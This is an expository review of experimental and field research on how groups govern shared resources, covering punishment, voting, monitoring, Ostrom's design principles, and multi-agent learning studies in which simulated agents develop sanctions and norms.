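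Past experience influenced the rules groups invented. Some participants had previously played a version in which private property was one way to limit harvesting. They wrote effective rules sooner, but those rules copied the private property system they knew. Newcomers needed one more round to manage the resource equally well, and they invented a wider variety of rules. So a group's decision to divide a resource into territories may reflect what its members have seen before as much as what suits the resource.

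In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) let participants pay for a change from open access to private property. Only half invested in it, even though participants had a direct stake in preventing overuse.

### Peer punishment in public goods games

The strongest case for peer punishment comes from a different kind of experiment, the public goods game. Each player decides how much of a private sum to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all players, whether they contributed or not. With five players and a multiplier of 2, each coin contributed returns 0.4 of a coin to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 of a coin while the group gains one.

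In experiments published in 2000 and 2002, Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Enough players did so to deter free-riding and raise contributions, despite the temptation to leave the punishing to others.

Higher contributions don't necessarily make the group richer. If someone in the five-player example spends 1 coin to take 3 from a free-rider, the group loses 4 coins. The punishment breaks even only if it leads to at least 4 more coins of contributions in the remaining rounds, and a short game may not have enough rounds left. Gächter and colleagues reported in 2008 that punishment brought net benefits in longer games, presumably because players continued to benefit from cooperation after most of the punishing was over.

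In 2008, Herrmann and colleagues found that players in some societies also punished people who had contributed generously, which is often called antisocial punishment. It destroys money and gives cooperators a reason to stop. The same year, Nikiforakis let punished players punish back, and both punishment and cooperation were then low. An experiment that hides who punished whom, or gives the target no chance to retaliate, can therefore make peer punishment look safer than it would be among people who know each other.

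The payoffs matter too. In the standard public goods game, every coin contributed is worth the same to the group, so larger contributions are always better. In a commons, some harvesting is good and only the excess does harm. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested peer punishment in a nonlinear game like a commons. Punishment did not increase cooperation or the yield, but nonbinding agreements did. These results agree with those from real-time harvesting and suggest that fines that work in a public goods game may not protect a fishery.

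In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested when punishment helps by varying 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds, whether players could chat, and how much a punishment cost the punisher and the punished player. The experiment is one of the largest on the subject, with 7,100 participants and 360 conditions. They ran each game with and without punishment, keeping everything else the same. They looked for patterns in a first wave of 320 conditions, then tested those patterns in 40 new conditions, running each 8 to 12 times.

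Their main outcome was efficiency, the group's earnings scaled so that 0 is what it earns if nobody contributes or punishes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything.

| | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment | Efficiency without punishment | Efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

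On average, punishment made people contribute more but left them poorer. The loss in the second wave was small and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect in that wave varied widely across settings, from a fall of 44 percent (0.72 to 0.40) to a rise of 29 percent (0.63 to 0.81). The study's headline figure of a 43 percent improvement comes from the first wave, where most estimates were less reliable because the researchers had run each condition only once and had to group similar ones together.

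Players in these games contributed nearly three quarters of their money even without punishment, which left limited room for punishment to raise contributions. It might do more for a group close to collapse.

Communication was the best predictor of whether punishment would help. When the researchers scrambled the information about chat in their statistical model, its prediction error rose by 60 percent, more than three times the rise for any other feature. Groups that can talk can say what they expect of each other and what a punishment is for. They can also avoid all punishing the same person. The experiment did not test these explanations separately, but the first fits the real-time harvesting game, where players changed their behavior after a fine only when the group could talk.

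Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate, which qualifies the 2008 finding that longer games make punishment worthwhile. The games lasted at most 30 rounds, and punishment might still become worthwhile without communication in much longer ones. Longer games helped less when players could see what others had earned, perhaps because they noticed that free-riders were doing well or could tell whom to retaliate against.

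The cost and strength of a punishment hardly helped to predict the result. This is surprising, since Ostrom's players fined more often when it was cheap, but fining more often does not necessarily make it more useful. Alsobay and colleagues also warn that their model may have picked up chance patterns in the first wave on this point.

Knowledge of the earlier research did not help people guess the outcomes. The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the second wave. Neither group's averaged predictions were noticeably better than giving the same average answer every time. The best statistical model explained about half of the variation and predicted better than all 553 individuals. So even experts who know that talk, time and cost all matter have trouble judging how these factors will combine in a particular group.

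A 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues likewise found that punishment increases contributions, and a second one in 2013 found that its effect differs between societies. The studies combined in a meta-analysis differ in many ways at once, and experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. Alsobay and colleagues avoid these problems with a single experiment, but because it used one pool of online workers, it can't show much about differences between societies, which the 2013 meta-analysis could examine.

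### Who chose the rules

People may accept a fine more readily if they had a say in it. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, players could choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. In this and several other studies, people switched to enforcement after failing without it, and then did better. However, the switch changes two things at once, because players gain a way to punish and those who chose it also know that the others in their group chose it too.

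DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, separated the effects of voting and enforcement. They put 160 undergraduates into 40 groups of four that harvested a shared resource. Some groups voted on a conservation rule, while the experimenters imposed one on the others. Some groups of each kind could enforce the rule with economic sanctions, and the rest could not.

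| | Could enforce the rule | Could not enforce the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voted on the rule | Most cooperation, which continued after enforcement ended | People who had lost the vote plundered the resource |
| Had the rule imposed | Least cooperation, which got worse after enforcement ended | More cooperation than with enforcement |

The best and worst arrangements therefore included the same sanctions. DeCaro and colleagues explain this using players' questionnaire answers. Players who had voted on the rule and could enforce it felt most secure, thought the procedure fairest and felt closest to their group. When the experimenters imposed the rule, enforcement seemed to replace people's own reasons for cooperating. This explanation is less certain than the difference in cooperation, because the feelings players reported after the game may partly result from how it went.

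Voting was not enough by itself, because people who lose a vote may ignore the rule. DeCaro and colleagues cite a public goods experiment in which, for this reason, a vote worked no better than a threshold set by the experimenters. Enforcement protected the majority from those it had outvoted, and the vote gave the majority a reason to see enforcement as legitimate.

In Vollan's experiments in southern Africa, groups of Namibians who already trusted one another cooperated less when rule-breakers faced sanctions. Groups of South Africans with less trust cooperated more, especially if they had voted unanimously for the sanctions. A penalty can reassure people who expect cheating and insult people who don't. This may partly explain why the same institution gets such different results in different places, but the two populations also differ in many other ways.

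### Students, short games and ready-made rules

A laboratory lets researchers give the same resource to many groups and change one rule at a time, which nobody can do with a real fishery. Researchers can also calculate in advance what selfish players would do and what the best possible outcome is, then measure how far a group's results are from each. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Matrix* that the simplest games achieve this clarity at the expense of realism, because they reduce cooperation to a single choice. In real life, people read each other's intentions from where they stand, what they look at and whether they wait. The real-time harvesting games restore some of these cues, and people as well as trained agents can play in simulated worlds such as Clean Up and Harvest.

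The harvesting experiments described here don't show whether people would fight over apples as the agents did, because participants couldn't shoot rivals to remove them from the field. A direct comparison would put five people in an open Harvest with the time-out beam, first without chat and then with it. If they mostly shot each other without chat and mostly divided up the trees with it, that would suggest the agents fought because they had no other way to influence their neighbors.

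Many of the participants were students. DeCaro and colleagues' volunteers were about 19 years old on average and attended the same American university. They had no families to feed from the resource and no history of quarrels over it, and they knew they could leave the group within 90 minutes. Real users of a commons have more to lose from a collapse, which could make them more careful, but they also have more to gain from taking an extra share in a bad year.

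The time limits probably distort the results in both directions. Four-minute harvests and token games of 20 to 30 rounds leave little time for the benefits of punishment to outweigh the losses it causes, so the experiments may undervalue it. They also leave little time for people to start breaking their promises. Agreements that survived three periods without further talk might not last three seasons, particularly as people leave and are replaced by newcomers who never promised anything.

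Even the groups that chose their own institutions had few options. Ostrom's players could set the size of a fine, but the experimenters supplied the fining system, and the computer collected every fine without dispute. It also reported exactly what each person had invested. Because the players paid to punish but not to monitor, these experiments can't show whether people would watch each other through the night to find out who was taking too much water.

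## What field studies of shared resources found

Farmers who share an irrigation canal have to find out for themselves who is taking too much water, and some communities have done so for centuries. The biologist Garrett Hardin gave a simple argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) for expecting such communities to fail.

Hardin's example was a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a small part of the damage to the grazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Many scholars concluded from arguments like this that only private ownership or government control could save a commons.

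Hardin's reasoning is sound for the pasture he described, and it also explains why agents in a crowded Harvest game strip the trees. But he assumed that anyone could graze any number of animals, and real herders often have rules about who may graze and how many animals they may bring.

### Ostrom's eight principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist behind the token experiments, compared commons that had lasted with others that had failed. Those that lasted included Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village forests, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, some of them many centuries old. One that failed was a fishery at Mawelle in Sri Lanka, where fishers took turns casting their nets but could not limit the number of nets. People kept adding nets, which mostly caught fish that other nets would have caught anyway.

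The survivors shared eight broad features, which Ostrom called design principles, though their specific rules differed. None of her clear failures had more than three of these features. The examples below come from her book and from *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010).

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | In 1483, the Swiss village of Törbel barred outsiders who bought land there from using its common pasture |
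| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | In Huayncotas, Peru, farmers maintain the canals in proportion to the land they irrigate |
| Users can help change the rules | In Nishikanbara, Japan, groups of water users revise their own daily rules |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Households near Jylachitti Forest in Nepal pay two guards and supervise them |
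| Graduated sanctions | One forest community in Maharashtra, India, strictly applies penalties that rise with the offense |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Valencia's water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral |
| Governments accept the users' right to organize | In Port Lameron, Canada, officials overlooked the fishers' own rules, which left those rules fragile |
| Smaller organizations nested in larger ones | Nine irrigation associations in the Philippines jointly maintain a dam |

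### Why anyone keeps watch

People are less tempted to leave monitoring to others, a form of second-order free-riding, if whoever does the monitoring also gains from it. Ostrom's cases show how a community can arrange this.

Suppose eight farmers share a canal, and one of them keeps taking water after their turn ends, so the others lose crops worth 7 in total. If the loss is spread evenly, each of the seven loses 1. If a night's watch takes effort worth 2, nobody has a selfish reason to keep watch, although it would save the group 7. But if the farmers irrigate in a fixed order, the whole loss falls on the farmer whose turn is next, who gains 5 by watching. That farmer is probably waiting at the gate anyway, so watching takes very little extra effort.

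Ostrom found this arrangement in Spain, where the farmer finishing a turn also had a reason to stop the next farmer from starting early. Cox and colleagues describe similar systems in Peru and New Mexico, in which farmers water one section of land before moving to the next. This saves water and means neighbors are around to see who is irrigating.

Other communities paid their monitors. In Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine. Some Japanese villages let their forest guards demand cash and sake from people they caught breaking the rules. But pay alone doesn't guarantee good monitoring. The guards at Jylachitti answered to local households, while at Dhulikhel, another forest in Nepal, the local authorities paid the guards and users did not supervise them. Overcutting was becoming a problem at Dhulikhel by the end of the study, but the forest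 also had unpopular rules, so the guards may not have been the main reason.

Many users will limit their harvest as long as most others do, and patrolling the forest also tells them whether others still are. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia. They used a public goods game to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and the conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol. This suggests that some people spend time monitoring because they care whether cooperation continues. The causation could also run partly the other way, since living in a well-run group may make people more willing to reciprocate.

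The choice of rules also affects how hard they are to enforce. Hertz and colleagues cite studies of long-lasting fisheries, which found that most rules set where, when and how people may fish, and few set how much they may catch. A Forests News article on Ostrom's work notes that measuring the quantity harvested is much harder. Anyone who sees a boat hauling nets during a closed season can tell that it is breaking the rules, but enforcing a quota requires someone to weigh the catch.

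### Small penalties and quick hearings

Ostrom had earlier studied cities, where penalties are high because offenders are unlikely to be caught. According to Forests News, she did not expect penalties to be so mild in forest communities, where offenders more often faced disapproval than heavy fines.

Frequent monitoring makes mild penalties more practical. If stealing wood gains someone 10 and guards catch one theft in 20, the fine must exceed 200 to make theft unprofitable on average. If they catch four in five, a fine of 13 is enough. The first penalty in a graduated system is often smaller than even that, but it still shows the offender that someone noticed and everyone else that the rule is in force. A first offense may also be a mistake or the result of a bad year, and a harsh fine could antagonize someone who would otherwise have gone back to obeying the rule. In the laboratory, some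 players who had been fined took revenge. Larger penalties for repeat offenders deal with people who are willing to keep breaking the rule and paying small fines.

Having graduated sanctions on paper is not enough. Cox and colleagues report that the three forest communities compared in Maharashtra all had formal graduated sanctions, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Some communities rely very little on sanctions. In Zimbabwe's Nkayi District, people preferred to spend time negotiating agreement over water. The village that seemed to manage its water best was also unusually active in farming and social life, so its members probably had many other reasons to stay on good terms.

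Even a mild sanction can start a quarrel if the accused thinks it unfair. Valencia's court offers irrigators a quick hearing before people who know the canals. In New Mexico, irrigation communities still share water under settlements that local courts reached more than a century ago. Traditional fishing communities at Chilika Lake in India had no workable way to settle disputes when outsiders began competing with them in the 1990s. The conflict turned violent in 1999, and four community members were shot.

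People are also more likely to follow a rule that lets them meet their everyday needs. At Dhulikhel, the municipality banned all harvesting of forest products, although villagers had long gathered leaf litter for animal bedding and fallen twigs for firewood. Few people complied, monitoring was ineffective, and pressure on the forest stayed high. Users who help write the rules can point out such problems beforehand, but a formal right to take part may achieve little. In Endabeg, Tanzania, residents belonged to the village assembly that governed the grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective and management failed.

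### Lobster territories and forest borders

Lobster fishers in Maine defend territories that the law does not recognize. The anthropologist James Acheson described these territories in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988). To fish from a harbor, a newcomer needed the acceptance of the group already working there, which Acheson called a harbor gang. Each gang kept outsiders off its grounds, usually starting with a warning, such as a knot tied around the buoy that marked a trap. If the intruder persisted, someone might cut the buoys off the traps so that the owner could no longer find them. This was illegal and could lead to retaliation, so people usually did it secretly and in moderation.

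Some gangs, mostly on islands, defended their boundaries strictly, while others let their fishing grounds overlap with their neighbors'. Acheson found that fishers in the strictly defended areas caught more lobsters per trap, and larger ones. Some of these gangs also limited how many traps their own members set, which would help the stock whether or not they kept outsiders away. State law also protected small, very large and egg-bearing lobsters, so territory was only part of the reason the fishery survived.

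Maine lobster fishers who cut rivals' traps are excluding them by force, much as agents do by tagging in Harvest. A fisher earns nothing directly by destroying a rival's gear, but having fewer rivals leaves more lobsters to catch. Unlike the agents, the fishers hold a territory as a group, recognize individual boats and warn people before doing damage.

Village fisheries commonly keep outsiders away, since villagers have little reason to limit their own catch if outsiders can take the fish they leave. On the Tanzanian island of Pemba, a conservation project that began in 2010 gave some communities legal rights over their forests. Communities without those rights later complained that people from the protected areas were cutting trees in their forests, and asked the government for the same rights.

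Researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology working on Pemba report that conflict between groups quickly erodes harvest rules when communities have no enforced collective rights. Communities that suffered more theft put more effort into guarding their borders but were laxer about their own members' harvesting. Imperial College London's *Believing environmental damage is done by others*, also based on Pemba, reports that knowing a forest is being damaged does not necessarily lead people to protect it, particularly if they blame outsiders.

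Simulations based on this fieldwork suggest that groups have to secure their borders before limits on their own harvesting can last. Patrolling the border is a public good, and in most of the simulations it spread only when guards could keep the wood they confiscated. As patrols drove thieves away, there was less to confiscate, so patrolling declined and the thieves returned. Once borders held, villages with sustainable limits became better off, and people elsewhere copied them. The model leaves out the risk that thieves fight back, so it may make patrolling look easier than it is.

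*Cooperation of the commons* (2021) evaluated a four-year program in Namibia that helped communities in randomly chosen areas manage shared rangeland and cattle. Eight of 13 indices of social and behavioral outcomes showed large, lasting improvements, but the rangeland, cattle productivity and household finances did not benefit, and some measures got worse. The study suggests that communities' inability to control grazing may have canceled out the gains from better cooperation.

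Communities may also need help from a higher authority to keep outsiders out. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, trace the weakness of a community fishery in Mexico to a lack of this support. Local fishers had set up marine reserves but could not control poaching by outsiders.

Boundaries do not always have to be sharp. Herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, move their animals to wherever rain has fallen. Their groups have overlapping territories and negotiate access as needed. A fixed border could trap a herd on dry land when the rain falls on the other side. Critics who cite such cases argue for more flexible borders, not for opening the land to everyone.

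### How often the principles accompany success

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. For 77 cases in those studies, they recorded whether management had succeeded and which of Ostrom's eight principles were present, leaving out anything the original study did not make clear. They split three of the principles in two because each combined different ideas.

| Feature | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
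|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
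| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Accessible conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Governments accept the right to organize | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested organizations | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common in the successful cases than in the failures. The association was statistically significant for all of them except nested organizations, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. Success was most strongly associated with having monitors who were users or answered to them. The evidence for graduated sanctions was weaker, since four cases succeeded without them and seven failed with them. Nearly all the successful cases had ways of resolving conflict, but so did more than half of the failures.

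Gaps in these figures could exaggerate the pattern. Only 36 of the 77 cases had usable information on graduated sanctions, and only nine failures had information on whether monitors were accountable to users. The same researcher usually described both the rules and the outcome of a case, and someone explaining a success may look harder for good institutions. Cox and colleagues also did not have two people code every case. Still, successes and failures differ so clearly on user boundaries and accountable monitors that a few miscoded cases would not remove the difference.

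Gibson, Williams and Ostrom looked more closely at enforcement, using data on 178 groups of forest users, collected with the same methods in about a dozen countries. The researchers classified each group as enforcing its rules often or rarely, based on how regularly its members monitored and sanctioned each other. They compared enforcement with the forest's condition, then checked whether the relationship held both in groups that cooperated in other forest activities and in groups that did not. They used this cooperation as a measure of social capital.

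In 93 of the 138 groups in that comparison, either enforcement was frequent and the forest was in good condition, or enforcement was infrequent and the forest was in poor condition. About 73 groups would have fitted this pattern if enforcement and forest condition were unrelated. The relationship held at both levels of social capital, whether or not a group depended heavily on the forest.

Gibson and colleagues' data do not fully support their conclusion that enforcement matters more than the other factors, or their argument that successful management requires it. At least 20 of the 138 groups had forests in good condition without frequent enforcement. Among groups with meetings and officials, enforcement had no significant relationship with forest condition. When the researchers put all the factors into one statistical model, which had complete data for only 71 groups, none was significant.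 The users also judged the condition of their own forests, and those who patrolled most may have been inclined to think patrolling was working.

*Forest commons and local enforcement* (2008) later used data from nine countries in the same research program. It found a strong positive relationship between enforcement and forest regeneration, even after allowing for group size and the forest's size and commercial importance. Those factors are therefore less likely to explain the earlier result.

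It is still hard to tell whether guards improve forests or declining forests lead people to hire guards. Cox and colleagues describe two studies from the Indian Himalaya with opposite results. In one, forests were in better condition where villages had hired a guard for more months of the year. In the other, which covered 95 community-managed forests, those with guards were in worse condition. The researchers thought that villagers had hired guards and imposed more fines because their forests were already in trouble. Guards may well have helped in both places, but comparing forests at one point in time can't show whether they did.

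### Randomly assigned monitoring

*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, combined coordinated trials in six countries to test whether monitoring itself makes a difference. The researchers introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. The resources were groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, surface water in China, and forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda.

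In most places, the program began with a community workshop. Organizers then chose and trained monitors, gave them incentives, such as money, to report regularly for at least a year, and shared the results with residents. The researchers measured the resource itself, for example by tracking forest loss, water pollution or the electricity used by wells.

Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased people's knowledge of it and satisfaction with it. Purohit, in a summary of the trials with the same title, reports that the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. The researchers chose at random which communities got the program, so the effects can't be explained by well-organized communities being more likely to choose monitoring.

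The researchers measured stewardship by asking about norms and willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, so the trials do not show that monitoring changed how people felt about conservation. Perhaps people used less because they expected others to notice, or because they now knew how little was left. The program did not add a standard set of penalties, so the results cannot show whether graduated sanctions would have reduced use further.

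In five countries, at least 80 percent of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter of the year. In Brazil, far fewer started, and participation then declined. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found less monitoring where community leaders or residents had trouble coordinating and where there were physical obstacles. Purohit adds that some communities could not use the measuring equipment and that the organizations running the program had a weaker local presence there. Well users can't see the water level or how much a neighbor is pumping, so groundwater is harder to monitor than a canal.

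Because the organizers gave monitors incentives, the trials provide little evidence about whether a community would fund its own monitoring. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring* reports that many environmental monitoring programs stopped when their funding ended, and that officials rarely used the accumulated reports. The trials also lasted only one year, which is a short test of institutions that Ostrom admired for lasting generations.

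### Selection, scale and people the rules exclude

Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they cannot show how often communities succeed. *Reflecting on the next generation of models for community-based natural resources management* (2010), a journal editorial, says that about as many community programs had apparently failed as succeeded. Later comparisons include more failures, but most have been small. Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023), in *The Commons*, cite a review that found 172 observational studies published between 1990 and 2004, only 36 of which had more than 30 observations. Some of the institutions could also be a result of long survival, because a community that has shared a pasture for 400 years has had more time to build courts and refine its penalties.

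The principles may work less well for larger resources or in communities with strong ties to outside markets. Cox and colleagues did not test them on large systems not run by communities. They cite evidence that irrigation communities with stronger market connections cooperate less, and that reef fishers near markets in Papua New Guinea had probably overfished the more valuable species. People who can earn a living elsewhere depend less on the resource and lose less if their neighbors shun them. Protecting one forest can also move the cutting to another, so gains in the protected forest may overstate the benefit to the region.

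Even in a successful commons, some users can fare badly. In their review, Agrawal and colleagues find that men often control common resources, while women have less access to them and face harsher penalties. In some places, men hold the formal rights to pasture and livestock, but women do the work of maintaining them. Powerful members can also use a group's institutions to their own advantage. The review finds that inequality tends to harm the commons itself.

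This especially complicates the evidence for boundaries. A rule that keeps out a commercial logging crew and one that keeps out a village's poorest families both reduce the number of people cutting wood. The forest may recover either way, so researchers can't tell from its condition alone whether users agreed to take less or stronger users took away the others' share.

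## Sanctions and norms among learning agents

People who share a long-lasting commons tend to penalize those who take too much. Agents in the first simulated orchards instead fired their beams at any agent in range, so most of their shots were not sanctions. Later experiments marked offenders, broadcast every shot or rewarded agents for punishing, which gave groups a better chance of developing and enforcing rules.

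### What a hit costs and who gains from it

Beams differ in how they affect both the agent that fires and the target. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) used a beam that freezes its target and fines it if it is hit again soon after. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) used one that takes points from both the agent that fires and the target. The table compares these beams with two earlier ones and with the fine that people could impose in the real-time harvesting experiment.

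| | Cost to the punisher | Cost to the target | What the punisher gains if the target learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out beam in Harvest | One step | 25 steps out of the game | Less competition for 25 steps |
| Fining beam (Hughes and colleagues) | 1 | 50 | Nothing |
| Freeze-then-fine beam (Vinitsky and colleagues) | One step | First hit: frozen for 25 steps. Second hit within 50 steps: loses 10 and spends 25 steps out of the game | Less competition while the target is frozen or away |
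| Punishing beam (Köster and colleagues) | 20 | 35 | A net gain of 15 if the target carries a mark, otherwise nothing |
| Fine between people | 1 token | 2 tokens | Nothing |

A person who pays a token to fine a neighbor gains only if the neighbor behaves better afterward. The same is true of an agent that uses the fining beam, although the fine is much larger relative to what the agent gives up to impose it. A time-out, however, benefits the shooter immediately, even if the target was harvesting carefully. The Swiss official who kept half of each grazing fine also profited from punishing, but only when he caught someone with too many cows.

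A zap that freezes or removes its target may be rivalry, punishment or both. It is more likely to be punishment if an agent's chance of being hit depends on its recent behavior, and if others still zap it when they have no use for its apples.

Even a deserved penalty may fail if the target can't tell what it was for. *Punish and Voice*, a public goods experiment with people, distinguishes punishment alone from punishment that also signals a norm, and reports that punishment increases cooperation when combined with such a signal. Similarly, fines in the harvesting experiments changed behavior only in groups that could talk.

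### An agent that learns what its group punishes

In their simulation, Vinitsky and colleagues treat every zap as a public expression of disapproval, and not zapping an agent within range as approval. They compare zapping to honking a car horn. A driver who honks may only be warning of danger, but other drivers often take it as a rebuke, and the overall pattern of honking affects how everyone drives.

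In this work, a social norm is a pattern of behavior that a group maintains through such sanctions. The agent that learns norms, called the Classifier Norm Model, works in four steps.

1. The simulation keeps a public record. Whenever one agent could have zapped another, the record stores what the potential shooter saw just beforehand and whether it fired. Every agent receives the whole record, including encounters it did not see.
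2. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that the group would punish the agent in it.
3. An agent that zaps someone gets a bonus if its classifier put that probability at 0.5 or more, and a penalty if the classifier put it lower. Holding fire brings neither.
4. The agent trains its policy on the game's reward plus these bonuses and penalties. The policy also receives the classifier's yes-or-no verdict as an input.

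In the main experiments, the penalty is twice the bonus. In their version of Clean Up, the bonus and the reward for eating an apple are both 1, so punishing the right agent earns an agent as much reward as eating an apple.

Because zaps are rare in the training data, Vinitsky and colleagues weight the examples so that zaps count as much in total as all the occasions without one. With this weighting, a well-trained classifier should give at least 0.5 to any scene that leads to a zap more often than average, even if most agents don't zap. This helps explain how a norm can grow from a small difference in how often agents zap in different scenes.

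For example, suppose a quarter of the agents that come into range are gray, and that agents zap the gray ones 6 percent of the time and the others 2 percent of the time, for an average of 3 percent. The classifier would rate gray agents at about 0.67 and the others at about 0.40, so agents would now get a bonus for zapping gray agents and a penalty for zapping others. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, in which a slight habit that arose by chance becomes a rule.

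People may also learn from each other how to enforce norms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish certain offenses learn general rules and apply them to new offenses.

### Agreeing on a berry

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agent in two environments where a group has to get its members to work and to agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share 384 sites that grow red, green or blue berries, and an agent can replant a site in another color. Each color grows at a rate proportional to its share of the sites, so berries grow three times as fast when every site has the same color as when the colors are evenly mixed. Agents get no direct reward for planting, and it takes time away from eating.

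The agents also have different tastes. Half of them get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. No agent prefers blue. The table shows roughly what each kind of orchard is worth to the group if agents eat whichever berry is nearest.

| Orchard | Growth compared with an even mixture | Average reward per berry | Growth × reward |
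|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The second world is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if agents clean mostly one kind, so agents that clean different kinds undo each other's work.

In both worlds, an agent takes on the color of the last berry it planted or the last pollution it cleaned. It turns gray after it has been eating without working, so a gray agent is usually a free-rider.

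Across 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of Clean Up, groups of norm-learning agents earned more on average than groups of the same learners without the classifier and its bonuses. These earnings include the penalties for being zapped but not the bonuses for punishing. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common color came to fill more than half of the orchard on average.

The norm-learning agents earned more without fighting less. They zapped each other about as often as the ordinary learners did in Allelopathic Harvest, and more often in Clean Up, but they differed in whom they zapped. In Allelopathic Harvest, they were more likely to zap agents that free-rode or planted the second most common color than agents that planted the leading one, which gave agents a reason to plant the leading color.

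Some of this pattern may have begun as rivalry. A gray agent has recently eaten, so it is probably standing among berries that another agent wants. Zapping it leaves those berries for the agent that zapped it, and the public record then shows that gray agents get zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earliest rule may simply have been to zap anyone who might compete for a visible berry. Rivalry is less likely to explain the zapping of planters of the second color, because they have no obvious reason to be closer to food than other planters.

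The bandwagon effect can also lead a group to a poor outcome. In some runs, the orchard became mostly blue. If agents happen to plant many blue berries early and zap the free-riders, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue, and anyone who plants red or green risks punishment. Agents that like red get no more from a blue orchard than from a green one, and agents that like green get half as much. A blue orchard is still better than a mixture, so the norm helps the group, but less than a red or green norm would.

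### Freezing the norm and hiding the record

Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part of the agent at a time in Clean Up, with ten runs for each change, to find out which parts mattered.

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped updating the classifier partway through training, after 50 million steps in Clean Up. When they let it keep learning, the group's return rose sharply and then quickly fell. They offer two possible explanations. Once free-riding becomes rare, the classifier no longer gets examples of agents punishing it and may stop classifying it as disapproved. Or agents may still be zapping cooperators at random, and the classifier may learn to recommend zapping them instead.

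The researchers' weighting of the examples could make the second problem worse. Even in a group where everybody works, some scenes will always draw more sanctions than average, and the classifier will tend to label them as disapproved.

Freezing the classifier avoids this problem but keeps the group from revising its norm. The agents' behavior can still drift, but a group that settled on blue berries would keep earning bonuses for enforcing blue. In the long-lasting commons that Ostrom studied, by contrast, users could usually help change the rules.

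In another test, each agent learned only from the zaps it had itself observed. These groups did better than ordinary learners, so a norm can form without the public record. They did worse than groups with the record, probably because each agent had fewer examples to learn from.

Finally, the researchers set both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple. An agent could then profit by zapping a cooperator if that gained it one extra apple. Returns fell slightly but stayed above those of ordinary learners.

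### How a pointless rule can help

Köster and colleagues removed almost all rivalry from their game. Berries are so plentiful that agents don't compete for them, and a hit deducts points without removing the target from play. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, eat berries of many colors for 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has trouble learning which one was harmful.

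The experiment compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, an agent that ate a pink berry got a mark that only the other agents could see. In the third, an agent got the same mark for eating a certain harmless berry. Agents gained 15 points for hitting a marked agent and lost 20 for hitting an unmarked one.

Without rules, the agents did not learn to avoid the poison. They did learn to avoid it in the other two conditions, and those groups scored higher even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Hitting a marked agent lowers the group's total by 20 points, about as much as a poisoned agent loses over seven berries, so the group can recover the loss fairly quickly if the punishment keeps an agent off the poison.

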